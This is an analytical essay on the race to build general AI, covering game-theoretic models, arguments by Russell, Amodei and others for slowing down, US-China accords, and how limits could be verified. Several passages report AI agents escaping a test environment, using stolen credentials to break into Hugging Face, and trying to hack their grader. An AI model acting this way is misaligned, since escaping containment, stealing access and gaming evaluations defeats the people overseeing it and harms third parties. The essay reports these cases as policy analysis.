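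A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If e falls to 0.5, the chance for two teams drops to zero.

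More surprisingly, information increases the risk. If the two bitter enemies know their own abilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to catch up, and a leader does the same if it sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal.

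The model supports Russell's claim that competition moves effort away from control, but only under certain conditions. Enmity in the model measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. If a team considers a disaster L times as bad as a rival's victory, its enmity e is 2/(1 + L) on the scale of the worked example, so L = 1 gives full enmity and L = 3 gives 0.5. Two teams that knew nothing about anyone's ability would therefore take full precautions if they considered a disaster at least three times as bad as a rival's victory. For five teams, it would have to be at least nine times as bad. Teams cut corners because they badly want to win or because they underestimate the disaster. The model also assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, whereas Russell thinks nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence at any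 speed.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also includes evidence from the AI industry. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. He adds that companies once held back some new models for many months, but by 2025 gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. This evidence is more relevant than Russell's example of self-driving cars, though it does not show how much the danger has grown.

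### Why a race may have no winner

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes its payoffs. At first, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because winning may not bring dominance. It then raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma.

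Only the order of these numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign them by judgment. They also apply the risk of catastrophe unevenly, because they do not reduce the payoff of a country that races alone, even though it can lose control too. Correcting this would make racing alone less attractive, but it would also make holding back worse for the country left exposed, which could strengthen its reason to race too.

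Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. Much safety research consists of tests that detect danger, but a developer that cannot stop gains little by learning that its next system is unsafe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Even AI that obeys its owners could still cause catastrophe through misuse, preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to machines.

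Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a winner would gain a decisive advantage, since this might require being many generations ahead, and a rival could steal the leading system. On a five-level scale of security, they place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. They don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, but their final payoffs imply that it should, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

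In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, including both of these authors, described three risks to a country that races: a rival may overtake it, it may provoke a war, or humans may lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. But AI makes war harder to avoid, because countries can't count a rival's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A race would also speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

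Rendall and colleagues argue that even rivals should want to share safety techniques. The United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, a country that learned how to control superintelligence would want others to know how. The objection about relative gains is weaker here, but it still has some force because a machine that reliably obeys its owner is also a more useful weapon.

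In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that rivals would not let anyone win. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that tried to build superintelligence would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. The threat of these attacks would deter everyone from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

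In the worked example, sabotage that merely stopped a project would remove both its danger and its benefits, so it would not change whether racing alone was worthwhile, but a risk of war would. If racing alone carried an additional expected loss of 0.2 from war, the threshold of 4 would fall to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat of sabotage would remain stable. Better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, and if projects become well protected against hackers, missiles will be the only way left to sabotage them. A government with poor intelligence could also attack the wrong building.

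### Doubts about decisive advantage, and a case for speed

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, political scientist James Fearon explains why he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents. To disarm a nuclear power, a country would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, with a plan it could never test. Even perfect missile defense would not be enough, because the other side could smuggle bombs across the border. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

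If Fearon is right, the values of +1 and −1 in the worked example are too large. Suppose they shrink to +0.25 and −0.25. The thresholds then fall from 4 and 8 to 1 and 2, and restraint becomes the better choice for many more governments. Fearon therefore supports Russell's conclusion but rejects the assumption behind Katzke and Futerman's argument. He also weakens their warning about war, since a country that trusts its deterrent has little reason to attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of losing the deterrent could be enough to prompt an attack. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI could itself become a threat, so he does not address Russell's main worry.

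Sarah Kreps argues for faster AI development in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have and may assume the worst. Faster and more open development would shorten that period. AGI could then help leaders forecast how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions and avoid wars that neither side wants.

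Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' systems are, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress since then favors his forecast. Speed and openness are also hard to combine, because a country trying to win has good reason to hide its methods. Kreps recognizes that a country could be at a disadvantage if it opened up and its rival did not. Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to expect competitors to take more risks if they learn how close they are to one another.

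## Whether the race can be stopped: the dispute up to December 2026

In 2019 Russell argued that a race to general-purpose AI made no sense. Since 2025 he has said more about why people who know the danger keep racing, and he puts much of the blame on governments.

### Why the companies keep going

In a September 2025 interview on the podcast The Trajectory, Russell compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, according to Faggella's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*. He wanted governments to set red lines they could enforce, and he thought states might begin with principles they already shared and leave the harder questions for later. Two months earlier, in Shanghai, he had talked more about attitudes and hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality", Yicai reported in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*.

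At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said he believed the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. He still saw collective action as a way out, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

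In a 2026 podcast, Russell said that a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business, "and no good would come of it." Gardels describes the podcast in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, written for Noema Magazine.

This is compatible with his older claim that losing control is infinitely bad for everyone, provided that one company's withdrawal barely changes the risk. Otherwise, a chief executive who believed the older claim should not care about angry investors. When one of five laboratories drops out, the other four may create the same danger at almost the same date, so the company that leaves bears the full loss and makes the world only slightly safer. The excuse is weakest for the leading company, because it sets the pace for the rest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part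 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

In the podcast, Russell also distinguished the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier, less noticeable one, when the time left before AI escapes control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If AI is three years from escaping and the solution is five years away, humanity is already two years short. Most of the people he talks to think that earlier point has passed. They may be wrong, since nobody knows either number, but the distinction explains why he considers a slowdown useful. In the example, delaying such AI by two years would close the gap, provided that research on control continued.

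He also said that people in the companies tell him they are not really working on the control problem because they have to get the next version out. By contrast, Amodei writes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his company, Anthropic, has always devoted a substantial part of its effort to studying and addressing the risks of AI.

Russell told his interviewer that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said they wanted to stop if everyone else did. Amodei's essays don't quite fit this. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on even if democracies slowed down. By November he was calling for a slower pace but still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

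The companies' employees have asked for something similar. On July 28, 1,134 people at companies building the most advanced AI published an open letter, which Amodei also signed, asking for new tools that could slow the automated development of AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party. Russell is therefore right that people inside the race want somebody to coordinate them, but most of them don't seem to want a halt.

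One chief executive, whom Russell does not name, told him that governments would not act effectively until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. This is a secondhand remark from one person, and a much smaller accident has already had some effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for changing his mind.

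### What Russell asks of governments

Russell submitted *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI that December. His main demand was that developers be required to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants already do. He admits that "safe" is too vague a requirement. As a minimum, he would require proof that a system will not do plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people.

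If a system crossed one of these red lines, its provider would have to shut it down and take it off the market at once, and might also pay a fine. The rule would apply to every copy of a model that anyone can download, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator switch it off. Russell says a system could meet all these requirements and still be dangerous.

Under Russell's proposal, companies would gain customers by being the first to prove that their system is controllable, rather than the first to release a powerful one, as happens today, so he expects them to do more research on control. This is his best answer to the trap he describes, because no company would lose its place by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. The proposal depends on the regulator keeping unapproved foreign systems out of the market, as medicines regulators do with unapproved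 drugs.

But nobody could pass the test at present. Russell himself writes that the workings of large language models remain a mystery, so no developer can prove that one will never defame anybody. Enforcing the rule as written would keep all such models off the market until someone found a new method. He may want that, but it is a far bigger step than the comparison with aviation suggests, because engineers already knew how to test an aircraft.

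A rule about release would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. One of the two models was not on the market, according to Fortune. As systems become more capable, more of the danger may come before release, and regulators would need to see how companies train and test their models.

Russell would back up the rules with hardware. In November 2026 he warned that open-weight models could, within a year, pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the software. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said one possible protection would be a security lock that manufacturers build into chips and nobody can remove. Few companies can make advanced chips, which would help. But the lock would have to distinguish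 dangerous programs from harmless ones, it would not affect chips already in use, and Beijing would have to agree to it because China is building up its own chip industry.

Russell again cites nuclear safety and the treaty on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, to show that a shared interest in control can lead to an agreement. Both examples fit his claim that a disaster would not spare the country that caused it. A thinner ozone layer harms people everywhere, whoever made the CFCs, and fallout from a reactor can cross borders.

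But countries had less to lose by giving up CFCs. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Outsiders could also detect violations. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, although a large one needs a lot of electricity and chips.

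The nuclear precedent fits a slowdown even less well. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their own power plants and review one another's reports, but they can build as many reactors as they like. Strict inspections aren't needed because a government that neglects its reactors endangers its own people first. Governments would have a much stronger motive to cheat on an AI slowdown, since they might expect secretly training a more powerful AI to give them an advantage over their rivals. These precedents are good evidence that rivals can agree on safety practices, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to limit what they build.

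### Amodei's case for a slower race that China does not lead

Amodei used to ask what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause. When people proposed one in 2023, models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that even one or two extra years spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

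He also believes time is running out. AI has improved much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

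His plan has three parts. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic has already committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. In November Amodei described this last part as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

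The controls protect the American lead, which a slowdown would use up. In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic adds that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in computing power. Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for a lead, but Amodei wants companies to start using the lead to slow down now, before anyone has won.

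Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the day after the November essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

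Amodei and Lifland agree that a lead is useful and disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. If one extra year is enough, Amodei's plan could work without China. If ten are needed, the plan would only delay the problem, and export controls might make the necessary deal harder to reach by persuading Beijing that Washington meant to win. Neither can show how long the work will take. Lifland's plan is more robust to that uncertainty because it keeps Amodei's approach as the fallback, but the pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would bargain.

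Other critics distrust those calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should regulate itself. A speed limit that keeps everyone in their current order suits the leader. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Amodei's warning seriously but argues that nobody should use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. These objections are a good reason to have somebody other than the leading company set the speed, but they don't refute the case for slowing down.

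### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel resembles a 1986 treaty, concluded five months after Chernobyl, that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The treaty made accidents harder to hide but did not slow the building of reactors.

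In the United States, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence on September 29. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is nearly the opposite of what Russell had asked for.

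Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Euronews reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

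The most specific result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week later, neither side had explained how this would work.

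So far the two countries have tried to make the race safer but not slower, and there is a sensible case for going no further. Small agreements are worth making even if larger ones are out of reach. A hotline doesn't set either side back in the race, and each can tell whether the other answers. A slowdown would require each to trust that the other had no hidden project, and a failed agreement might leave them more suspicious than before.

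Russell could accept all of that and reply that it doesn't address his main worry. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't help anyone control a machine more capable than they are. The talks support his claim that rivals recognize a shared interest in safety, but not yet his claim that this interest is strong enough to make them hold back.

American voters might accept more. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. But telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast is easier than supporting a treaty that might let China catch up.

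### Agreed limits and how to check them

OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply to Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Karpf, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, also responded favorably.

Public agreement between such fierce competitors is some evidence for Russell's view that companies would accept restraint if it applied to everyone. But praising an essay is easy, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can bind Chinese laboratories.

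Amodei's proposed limits on the speed of progress would also need a way to measure that speed. A single number would be easy to compare, but companies might keep it down while racing to make their models more capable in ways it didn't measure.

Embedded evaluators could notice much that a single number does not show. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would be harder to use between countries, because an inspector who sees how a laboratory trains its models also sees the secrets its government most wants to protect. The US government already fears Chinese theft of such secrets.

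Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Take the earlier worked example, in which a state that races alone expects 0.8 − 0.2L and two racing states each expect −0.3L, where L is how bad they consider a loss of control. Suppose a state secretly breaks an agreement, and its rival discovers this with probability d and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth:

(1 − d)(0.8 − 0.2L) + d(−0.3L)

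Keeping the agreement is worth 0. At L = 2, the state would cheat if nobody could catch it, but a chance of detection above 40 percent would deter it. At L = 1, the chance would have to be above about 67 percent. A government that did not mind losing control at all would cheat unless detection was certain, so inspection works best on states that already share some of Russell's fear.

The calculation assumes that the rival discovers the cheating early enough to catch up. If self-improving AI can give one side a decisive advantage within a few months, an inspector who needs a year to detect cheating will be too late. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI would therefore also make an agreement easier to enforce, because it would give inspectors more time.
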